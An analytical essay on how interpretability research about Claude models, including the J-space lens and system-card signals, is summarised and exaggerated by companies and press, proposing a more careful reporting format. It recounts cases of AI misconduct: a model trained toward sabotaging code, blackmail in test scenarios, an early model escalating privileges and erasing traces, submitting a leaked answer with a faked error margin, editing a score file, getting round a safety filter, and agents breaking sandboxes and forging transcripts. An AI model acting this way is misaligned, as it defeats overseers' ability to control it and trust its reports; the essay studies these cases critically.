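Here *h* is an activation in a middle layer, and *h′* is an activation near the end of the network, at the same word or a later one. To read a new activation, the researchers multiply it by *J* and then apply the model's usual step for turning its last activations into word scores, which produces a ranked list of words. Averaging removes what is specific to any one text, so the list contains words that the activation would tend to make the model write in many contexts. Activations that combine only a few of these word directions, usually at most 25, make up what the researchers call the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

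A high rank for "fraud", like an active deception feature, may only reflect what the model is reading. Concepts sometimes appeared even when the researchers had told the model to ignore them, and mentioning a concept could make it appear almost as strongly as telling the model to concentrate on it.

The best evidence that the model uses these words comes from swapping them. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" ranks high, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, the language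 and the continent. In a larger test, with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. It failed mostly where the original word was only weakly present.

Another experiment shows that a word can rank high during a task without affecting it. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" ranked high whatever the task was. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" made Claude name the language as French and changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish.

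### From "disposed to say" to "not telling us"

*A global workspace in language models* (2026) is Anthropic's summary for general readers. News coverage began on the day of publication with Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026). Later coverage included The Indian Express' *Anthropic researchers find Claude has a hidden ‘thinking’ workspace*, ABP Live's *Anthropic Found A Secret Thinking Space Inside Claude*, Tahir's *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI* (2026) and Au's *Inside AI’s mind*, a column in Hong Kong's The Standard.

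| Text | Description of the J-space | Limit on claims about consciousness | Origin of the "sabotage" model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Words an activation is "disposed to make the model say"; also "thought processes" | In the introduction | Full training history |
| Anthropic, summary | Words "on its mind"; "hidden thoughts" | Near the start and in a section at the end | "deliberately trained to be misaligned" |
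| Anthropic, posts and video | "what Claude is thinking, but not telling us" | None in the posts that Axios and Tahir quote | "secretly trained to sabotage code" |
| Axios | "space to ponder" | Second paragraph | Quoted from the post |
| The Indian Express | "on its mind" | After the account of the experiments | Not in the headline or opening |
| ABP Live | "Secret Thinking Space"; "on its mind" | Not in the headline, bullet points or opening | Not in the headline, bullet points or opening |
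| Au | "small thinking room" | Last paragraph | Example not used |

The company used the phrase "on its mind" to qualify its finding. It explained in its summary that an active pattern does not mean the model is writing the word, "just that the word is on its mind". The Indian Express and ABP Live kept the phrase in quotation marks but turned the qualification into the main claim, reporting that an active pattern means the model has the word on its mind.

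Anthropic also wrote the strongest line. Its summary describes seeing what Claude is "thinking but not saying", which could describe anyone who is quiet. In the video, this became "We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us", which suggests that Claude is keeping something from people. Tom's Guide used that sentence as a headline. Even "hidden" and "mind" have precedents in the summary, which refers to "hidden thoughts" and to how "Claude's mind works".

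Journalists added words that make Claude seem more like a person. Claude "ponders" in Axios' headline and "puzzles" in MIT Technology Review's, *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts* (Heaven, 2026). ABP Live called the space "secret", and Tom's Guide called it a "brain space". But the idea that Claude has thoughts it doesn't share was already in Anthropic's material.

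The posts that Axios and Tahir quoted left out the caveat about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues use "conscious access" for information that a system can report and reason with, and take no position on whether this involves subjective experience. The summary also states early on that the results don't tell us whether Claude is conscious in the way people are. One of the quoted posts, however, explains that thoughts become "consciously accessible" when they enter a workspace in the brain, then reports finding "something similar in Claude". *A global workspace in language models*, a notice on the website of the neuroscience group Unicog, also mentions a "strikingly similar divide inside Claude" without including the caveat.

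Some journalists then restored the caveat. Axios told readers in its second paragraph that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels or experiences anything, and counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper. Au kept the denial of feelings but followed it with a joke about the AI industry needing hype. So the caveat was most likely to be dropped from the shortest texts, including the company's own, while longer articles often kept it.

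### The model that learned to cheat

The sabotage example is the most likely to persuade a reader that the lens can reveal a plan to deceive. In the post that Axios quoted, Anthropic reported that words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" appeared at the start of ordinary coding answers in a model "secretly trained to sabotage code". Anthropic put the finding and the model's unusual origin in one sentence, and Axios quoted them together, so a reader would at least know that this was not the Claude that customers use.

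The phrase "trained to sabotage code" simplifies what happened. The model's developers first trained it on artificial documents describing ways to cheat at coding tasks. They then rewarded it in coding environments, where it learned to cheat, and it began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had directly trained. Later safety training made it behave well in tests that resembled chats, but it still misbehaved when working as a coding agent. The summary uses the simplified phrase in a figure caption, but its main text says more accurately that the training "led it to write subtly sabotaged code".

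Gurnee and colleagues compared versions of this model from three stages of training with an ordinary model, using 40 coding requests. They counted how often words related to deception reached the top ten, which almost never happened in the ordinary model. The words were already common in the version trained on the documents alone, before anyone had rewarded the model for cheating. Perhaps the documents gave the model an intention to cheat, or perhaps they only taught it to associate coding with texts about cheating. Gurnee and colleagues could have begun to separate these explanations by removing the words and checking whether the code changed, but in this experiment they only read the words. A comparison model trained on documents about *catching* cheats would also help separate them.

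The summary's claim that the model's "malicious goal was evident in the J-space" goes further than this evidence. But the summary's writers did not remove a hedge from the paper, because Gurnee and colleagues themselves describe the words as a representation of "deceptive intent". They warn that a model could carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without any sign of it in the J-space, but that warning doesn't cover the possibility that the words might appear without a plan behind them.

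In another example, a hedge about intent survives, but only just. Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. As it decided to do this, the word "realistic" ranked high in the lens's output. According to both the paper and the summary, this "likely" indicates that the model meant the false data to look plausible. But the summary's sentence begins by saying that the lens reveals the model's "intentions", so anyone who quotes only the beginning will leave out "likely".

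### How 13 in 180 became a threat

Press reports can drop numbers as well as hedges. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 six versions of the blackmail scenario, 30 times each, and it never attempted blackmail. They then ablated words that suggested the model had recognised a test, such as "fake" and "fictional". It now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%. In the large majority of the others, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The researchers concluded that recognising the test was only part of the reason for the good behaviour.

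Anthropic's summary replaces the 7% with "some of the time" and leaves out the reasons for refusing. It also states that Sonnet 4.5 "never" resorts to blackmail in this scenario, although finding no blackmail in 180 runs is compatible with a rate of 1%. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *Anthropic研究发现Claude内部自发组织出类人类意识机制的结构* (2026), gives no frequency. Its opening summary says that once the signs of a test had been erased, Claude went straight ahead and made the threat.

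Huxiu's commentary is otherwise a careful criticism of Anthropic's framing. Huxiu accepts that the research explicitly separates function from experience, but argues that the title, the theory and the comparisons with people create an impression of an inner life that this distinction can't undo. Huxiu also complains that the talk of consciousness overshadowed the more important safety result, but then overstates that result. By contrast, the blogger thezvi quoted both the 13 in 180 figure and the passage about the model's ethical reasons in *No Space Like J-Space*, so readers could see how limited the effect was.

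### Corrections and dismissals

Within days, some readers thought Anthropic had admitted that Claude was conscious. In the podcast episode *Does Claude Have Private Thoughts?*, Newport (2026) quotes a post on X announcing this. In August, Bergmann (2026) reported in an IBM article, *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, that both admirers and opponents had often read the work as a claim of consciousness. Bergmann corrected them by restating the claim as an analogy between the J-space and one model of conscious thought, and quoted the summary's denial in full.

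That correction appeared five weeks after the headlines and kept some of the original vocabulary, describing the lens as a way to decode whatever is "on the model's mind". An earlier explainer, Hugging Face's *J-Space*, used such language more sparingly. It drew on the Spanish experiment to distinguish two ways a model can use the same fact, and warned that calling one of them "conscious" would be "getting ahead of ourselves".

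Newport, a computer scientist, made the opposite error. On the podcast, he compared a language model to rows of scholars who pass a text along and add notes to it, and argued that Anthropic had merely decoded some of the notes. He thought the research was good but showed nothing new, and that the public had no reason to care. Newport has a point about some of the wording. Anthropic stressed that the J-space "emerged on its own", but everything a neural network learns emerges in training without anyone programming it. Other researchers had also been developing similar methods for years, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

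The main result is that a small part of the notes has most of the effect on the answer, which the picture of scholars and notes doesn't predict. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues used a separate method to find the direction for an unspoken concept, then split that direction in two. The part inside the J-space accounted for about 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, yet swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also kept the J-space from changing. Someone who doubts that the J-space should be called a workspace could still find this result informative.

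Newport seems to have missed these figures because he relied on the summary. On the podcast, he quotes it as if it were the paper, then complains that Anthropic publishes "glorified press releases" when it should publish real computer science. The technical paper has the equations, failure rates and code he wanted. A summary that overstates a finding can also lead a sceptical expert to dismiss the finding.

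### What studies of health news found

The J-space coverage is one case, and the articles discussed here are not a random sample, so research on health news gives a better idea of how often exaggeration starts before journalists are involved. In 2014, the psychologist Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the scientific papers behind them and 668 resulting news stories. They found that 33% of the press releases made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a press release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not. For claims about people based on animal research, the figures were 86% and 10%.

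These are correlations, and some findings may tempt press officers and journalists to exaggerate independently of each other. A randomised trial published in 2019 by Rachel Adams and colleagues addressed this by changing the press releases. Nine British press offices supplied 312 releases, and the researchers suggested changes to some of them, such as matching the headline and main claim to the strength of the evidence, or stating explicitly whether the study could show cause and effect.

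Press offices did not always accept the researchers' changes, so the groups as originally assigned differed only slightly. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases when the researchers had asked for a matching headline and 52% when they had not. The difference was much larger, 60% against 32%, when the releases were sorted by the wording they actually used, but this comparison is less protected by randomisation because careful press offices may also differ in other ways. The trial found no sign that careful wording reduced a study's news coverage, which removes one of the main excuses for exaggerating.

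The trial's result for separate caveats is less encouraging. About 20% of news stories included an explicit caveat about cause and effect when the press release had one, and none did when it didn't. Journalists usually have to include the main claim in some form, but they can cut a separate caveat without leaving a gap, which is a good reason to build the limit into the claim.

Many people now rely on language models to summarise research. In a 2025 study, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee tested ten models on nearly 5,000 summaries of scientific texts, looking for changes such as "the treatment was effective in this trial" becoming "the treatment is effective". Several of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as those by human experts to contain a broad generalisation, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse.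 These models are now old, so the rates may have changed, but a summary of an interpretability finding could contain the same type of error. For example, "A model trained on documents about cheating had deception-related words in its J-space" could become "Claude secretly thinks about fraud".

### Writing the sentence that others will quote

These studies concern health claims, not machine minds, and a company that posts on X also reaches readers without a journalist. Still, both they and the J-space case indicate that authors have considerable influence over what others repeat. The origin of the sabotage model reached Axios' readers because it was in the same sentence as the finding. A better version of that sentence would be: "In a model trained on documents about cheating, words such as 'fraud' appeared at the start of ordinary coding answers, but we haven't tested whether they affected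 the code." It is longer, but a journalist would have to cut it deliberately to turn it into a claim about a malicious goal.

Titles need the same care because journalists often base headlines on them. Gurnee and colleagues state in their title that representations "form a global workspace", but say in the introduction that they don't claim to have found the full architecture that global workspace theory ascribes to the brain. They also use the more modest term "workspace-like", which would have fitted in the title.

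A figure can circulate without the surrounding text, so its caption should also state the finding's limits. The summary's caption for the sabotage example mentions the model's training, but its caption for the swap from France to China just gives three successes. Adding "the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials in a larger test" would have shown readers that the swap often fails.

Researchers should write the short version of a finding themselves, but Anthropic's post and video show that this isn't enough. Someone should also read each sentence as if it were the only one a reader will see. For the engineer, the shortest version is probably the subject line of an email to the manager. "Deception detected in delivery assistant" would be accurate only under a specific definition of deception, and nobody will forward that definition with the email. With "False parcel message; signal found, motive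 not tested", the manager would know that motive was not tested even without opening the email.

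## How have developers reported suspicious internal signals, and what would a better report say?

Companies that build large models usually release each new one with a system card, a long report on their tests and findings. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of users in April 2026, has 32 pages on the model's internals. Some of those pages describe a real version of the engineer's problem, in which signals with names such as "strategic manipulation" were active while the model did things it should not have done.

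### Two apparent cover-ups

Both cases come from coding sessions inside Anthropic. In the first, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to make the edits with privileges it was not supposed to have. It called this approach "sneaky" and designed the change to remove itself afterwards. A comment in its code explained the removal as a way to keep later file comparisons clean, which Anthropic concedes is "technically a plausible justification". But features labelled "strategic manipulation" were active during the clean-up, and another labelled as concealed or deceptive action was active when the model wrote a key line. The activation verbaliser, an early version of the tool that turns activations into English, described the step as "cleanup to avoid detection".

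In the second case, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. A search the model wrote for another purpose returned the answer by accident. The model submitted the leaked figure without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

That last phrase comes from the model's written reasoning, so a reader can suspect concealment without seeing the model's activations, which mostly add detail. For example, no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search. This fits the view that it found the answer by accident, though an inactive feature is weak evidence of innocence. In the first case, the model gave an innocent reason for tidying up, and "sneaky" described only how it got in. The conclusion that it was hiding something therefore depends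 much more on the internal signals, so the first case is the better test of how Anthropic reported them.

The public versions were shorter. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team opened a thread on X by reporting "notably sophisticated (and often unspoken) strategic thinking", which sometimes served unwanted actions. TechRadar reproduced the post and wrote that the model appeared to reason strategically and then hide its actions from the user. Transformer wrote in its headline that Claude Mythos "knows when it's breaking the rules" and "tries to hide it".

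### How the signals got their names

To monitor the model during training, Anthropic started with a list of concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated procedure built pairs of contrasting texts for these concepts and used them to find matching features in a sparse autoencoder. Contrasting pairs are a better basis for labeling a feature than the passages that activate it most strongly alone, because the feature has to respond differently to two otherwise similar texts. The card also shows the top-activating passages for each pictured feature, so readers can judge the label.

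Anthropic gives no score for how well any label predicts when its feature will be active on new texts. It added features to the list after noticing them in transcripts it was already investigating, and it doesn't explain how it chose the ones it shows for the cover-ups. If researchers pick a feature because it was active in a suspicious transcript, its activity there is not independent evidence that the suspicion was right.

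The label "strategic manipulation" also appears in a case where the model searched files for the criteria for grading its work. Searching for the criteria and removing a trace are both improper, but only removing a trace hides anything. The label apparently covers a broad range of misconduct, so readers can't infer from it why the model removed the trace.

The verbaliser's phrase has a similar weakness. Readers can check "cleanup" against the code, but "to avoid detection" is a claim about purpose, and the tool's training does little to make such claims accurate. Anthropic warned in the card that the verbaliser may invent details, and advised trusting concepts that recur across several words. Avoiding detection did recur, so the activations probably contained something about it. But a security engineer reading the same code would also be thinking about detection. Readers also couldn't examine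 the method in April, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't publish their account of it until a month later.

Anthropic reported another session more carefully. A safety filter had stopped the model from writing a risky setting into a script, and the model planned to let the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active although the text mentioned neither. The verbaliser, however, described the plan as a legitimate way to meet the request. Anthropic concluded that the features indicated that the model was getting around a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". A lay reader would miss that distinction, which would have been just as useful in the account of the clean-up.

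In another case, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, and it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as the model considered doing this. Anthropic writes that the model "internally represents" ignoring the restriction "as morally wrong", but gives only the feature's name as evidence.

### Rates for innocent cases

Anthropic flagged a training transcript if any feature's strongest activation reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Each feature would therefore flag about 1% of transcripts like those in the set, whether or not anything was wrong with them. The card doesn't give the number of features, but if there were, for example, 30 independent ones, together they would flag about 26% of ordinary transcripts.

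A Claude model then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and Anthropic discarded groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. This sensibly saved the reviewers' time, and it means Anthropic had counted, or could easily have counted, many of its false alarms. But the card omits both the number of transcripts flagged and the share discarded.

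The two cover-ups have no comparison, so a reader can't tell how often the "strategic manipulation" features are active in an ordinary coding session, or in one where the model deletes temporary files for good reasons, as programmers and coding models often do. If the features are active in half of those harmless clean-ups, seeing them active can at most double the odds that a given clean-up was a cover-up.

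Anthropic's reporting on test awareness was much better. It ran simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, removed those that mentioned testing openly, and applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns. Of these turns, 83.0% showed no awareness of a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed awareness. Shortening this to "unspoken test awareness in 7.6% of interactions" would be inaccurate, because the 7.6% includes a minority of turns in which the model mentioned the test, and because a turn is only one reply in a conversation. Unspoken awareness appeared at least once in 28.7% of conversations.

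The comparison set was 465 transcripts of real coding sessions, with about 2,700 turns. Seven turns, or roughly 0.3%, showed awareness, so the signal was nearly 30 times as common in tests as in real use. Anthropic rightly warns that false alarms could be more frequent in real conversations where more is at stake, since fixing a bug is very different from facing a shutdown threat. It also discloses that a second measure, a probe for test awareness, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Anthropic could have used the same transcripts to make a first estimate of how often the manipulation features are active when nothing is wrong.

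### What steering showed, and where nobody steered

The card contains several causal tests. Anthropic took sessions in which an earlier version had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let the model continue while steering it. The emotion-vector result that Peiris cites came from this method. Steering towards positive emotions apparently led to more destructive actions because the model deliberated less, while steering with vectors for a careful personality led to fewer.

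An active misconduct feature, such as one for "manipulation", may be holding the model back from misconduct, though readers told only that it was active will naturally assume the opposite. In one session, the model had searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. When Anthropic strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model tended to stop, call the task unsafe and refuse. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model also searched less for credentials, but because it approached the task in ordinary ways. In some other settings, moderately amplifying such a feature made misconduct more likely, while amplifying it further made misconduct less likely. Anthropic suggests that such a feature contains both the idea of the forbidden act and something like disapproval of it.

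Anthropic reports no steering or ablation for either cover-up, so we don't know whether the manipulation features contributed to the clean-up, restrained it or had no effect. In a separate part of the card, on models that seemed to have a grader in mind during training, Anthropic says that it did not test for a causal effect. It makes no such statement about the cover-ups, where one was needed more.

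Anthropic steered an early version of the model away from three directions related to test awareness, using random directions as controls. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mostly because the model helped more with harmful requests. Scores for deception hardly changed, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. In Gupta and colleagues' terms, this is causal-mechanistic evidence that something connected with test awareness restrains the model. Readers can also use it to judge roughly how much to discount the good test results, which they couldn't do from the 7.6% alone.

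### The worst examples, from early versions

Anthropic reviewed the most worrying groups of transcripts by hand and presented a few "out of many more" as case studies. Examples chosen this way are good for finding problems but can't show how the model usually behaves. The company put apparent cover-ups in internal testing at below 0.001% of interactions, but that rate measures the behaviour and doesn't show how often the signals appear.

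The card states at the start of the section that the analyses used various early versions of the model, which may not represent the final one. The account of the cover-ups repeats this in its opening paragraph and adds that Anthropic has not seen the behaviour in the final version. Anyone reading in order would be unlikely to miss this. However, the figure captions say only "Claude Mythos Preview", as does the first post of Lindsey's thread. Transformer's headline uses the present tense to say that "Claude Mythos" hides things, although the article itself attributes the misconduct to early versions. Every figure caption had room for "an early Mythos Preview".

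### The clean-up, rewritten

A report of the first cover-up for a lay reader might go like this. It uses only figures that Anthropic supplied and marks the others as missing.

"An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself file access it was not allowed to have, then removed the traces. It wrote that this kept file comparisons clean. We saw apparent cover-ups in under 0.001% of interactions, and none in the final version."

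During the removal, a 'manipulation-text' signal was active. We do not report how well that name fits, how often the signal appears in cover-ups, or how often it appears in harmless clean-ups. We also report no test of whether it affected the removal.

A second tool described the removal as avoiding detection, but it can invent details.

We have behavioural evidence that the model removed traces of the access, but no evidence yet of why. It may have been hiding something, tidying up, or following a pattern from malicious code in its training data. We would suspect hiding more if it left the traces whenever the user had approved the access, and less if it removed them even then.

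The rewritten version is less exciting than "cleanup to avoid detection", but a security manager would still want to know about it, because its first sentence describes a serious breach whatever the motive was. Anthropic could also look for harmless clean-ups in its ordinary coding sessions and count how often the signal appears in them. If it appeared in none of several hundred, Transformer's headline would look much more reasonable, although Anthropic would still need the test with user approval to investigate the purpose of the clean-up.

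### Later cards and statements

The alignment summary in Anthropic's June card for Claude Mythos 5 says that the model still sometimes acts recklessly or destructively for a user, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". In April, the company had reported "some degree of awareness" that an action was unsafe or against the rules. It had added that, in the hunt for credentials, neither tool gave clear evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong. The June sentence includes no such qualification and gives no rate, and it appears in the part of the card that most people will read.

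The June card introduced more detailed measurements of awareness. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the card, reports that in coding tasks with a high risk of gaming the grader, about 24% of training episodes contained hidden awareness of being graded, and 6% involved trying to exploit it. The effect was on how the model presented its work, not on the code. That detail is useful because a reader who sees only the 24% figure might suspect that a quarter of the code was rigged.

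By November the headline figure was higher still. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the blogger cheema, examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which 43% of test transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness. The year's figures measure different things, so the almost sixfold increase between them doesn't mean that awareness rose by that much.

| Card | Figure | Share of what | What counted |
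|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 7.6% | The model's turns in test conversations | Signs of test awareness, spoken or not |
| Mythos Preview, April | 28.7% | Separate test conversations | Unspoken signs at least once |
| Mythos 5, June | About 24% | Training episodes in coding tasks with a high risk of gaming | Hidden awareness of being graded |
| Mythos 5.2, November | 43% | Full test transcripts | A judge linked the awareness to something the model did |

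Only figures on the same scale can show a trend. On the November scale, three earlier models scored 36%, 35% and 32%, so the increase was real but much smaller.

More reports should separate a state's presence from its effect, as the November scale does. A score of 1 means the state is absent, and 2 to 5 means the evidence is weak or the state has no visible connection with anything the model does. Only from 6 upwards do the readings connect it to a concrete choice. But that connection is a judge model's assessment, made after an investigator has examined the transcript with interpretability tools. Nobody has to remove the state and see whether the choice changes. A judge can easily find a connection between a model's suspicion of a test and its decision to behave well, even if the model would have behaved well anyway. As cheema complains, the card gives little or no estimate of whether awareness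 makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. In April, Anthropic had at least measured this on an early version.

Anthropic reports behaviour more fully than it reports internal signals. The November tests included over 1,800 scenarios in a weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Readers get the number of cases, a definition that mentions no motive and a comparison with other models, whereas none of the cover-up signals were reported with all three.

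OpenAI's most closely studied misconduct report of the year concerns a July cybersecurity test at OpenAI in which agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" appear in neither OpenAI's 51-page report nor the 91-page report by the outside evaluator METR. METR relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, and could not run the main model afterwards. Readers of these reports can't mistake a feature's name for a motive, but they depend on what the agents wrote, and the agents had looked for ways to forge their own transcripts. METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it checked.

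Henry sees a missed opportunity but admits that the tools for such an investigation are young. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar point in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). It thought most existing techniques struggled with long tasks carried out by agents. In the same paper, the team gave up trying to fully reverse-engineer models and turned to directly useful problems.

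Anthropic's team described a comparable change of direction on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, Lindsey writes, so monitors that read only text may miss more. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Some of Anthropic's monitors now rely on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The update also names "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment" as part of the team's job, and puts "thinking" in quotation marks when describing what a model was doing as it acted.

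The statement about reliability is Anthropic's plainest description of these tools' limits, and it applies even more to the earlier verbaliser used in April. It would have been worth printing beside "cleanup to avoid detection". But Anthropic doesn't give the tools' error rate there, and readers still need it to assess any particular finding.

By the end of 2026, Anthropic's cards regularly include evidence from inside the model, distinguish what a model mentions from what it leaves unsaid, and compare successive models. Outside scrutiny is also growing. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compared Anthropic's cards with OpenAI's and Google's on transparency and on how far others could verify them. Reports still rarely include false alarm rates for individual features, tests on harmless look-alikes, or experiments on whether a signal affected the act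 it accompanied. Caveats also tend to appear only in the technical document. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on Anthropic's May announcement of natural language autoencoders, identifies three structural problems that the paper acknowledges but the press release omits.

### What the fuller format would cost

The added length is the smallest drawback. Anthropic's April section contains 13 case studies in 32 pages, and a 150-word statement for each would total about 2,000 words, some of which would replace existing text. The cards are already so long that few people read them through. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card by the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026), lists 37 entries in its contents, one of them for the analysis of the model's internals. A short, self-contained statement might be the only part of that analysis that a busy official reads.

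Delay is a more serious worry. *Section 4a*, a summary of the April card, notes that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour period of alignment testing before its staff could use Mythos Preview in agentic tools. A day is probably enough to rerun one session many times with a signal ablated, but it is unlikely to be enough to collect harmless look-alikes for every worrying feature. The format lets a company mark any numbers it lacks as missing, though, so it could publish at once and fill the gaps in a later edition. Those gaps may become permanent, since nothing forces anyone to return to them after the launch.

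The hardest problem to avoid is that a real warning could sound routine. If every finding comes with the same headings and rival explanations, and several figures marked as missing, readers will learn to skim, and the finding that matters will look like the rest. System cards may already have this effect. When David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in protest at its safety culture, Mowshowitz described the Astra card in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* as "screaming that things are horribly wrong, for those with ears to hear". That is one commentator's reading, but if it is right, most readers missed the warning.

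Companies can reduce this risk by reporting how worried they are separately from how much they know. The first line of a report could state what the model did and how the company responded, for example that the model gained access it was not allowed to have and the company withdrew that version from use. The level of evidence can come next. As with the shop's £1,000 pause, the report can lead with firm action without overstating the probability. Companies should also reserve the full format for findings that suggest a motive, because using it for every active feature would make the important findings harder to notice.

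Without the format, readers could also be falsely reassured. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One concerns a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had attacked outsiders' computers. Anthropic wrote that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this. A misconfigured test can explain how a model got the opportunity to attack someone, but not why it took that opportunity. In the format above, Anthropic would have had to list misconfiguration as one of the rival explanations and state which test, if any, supported it over the others.
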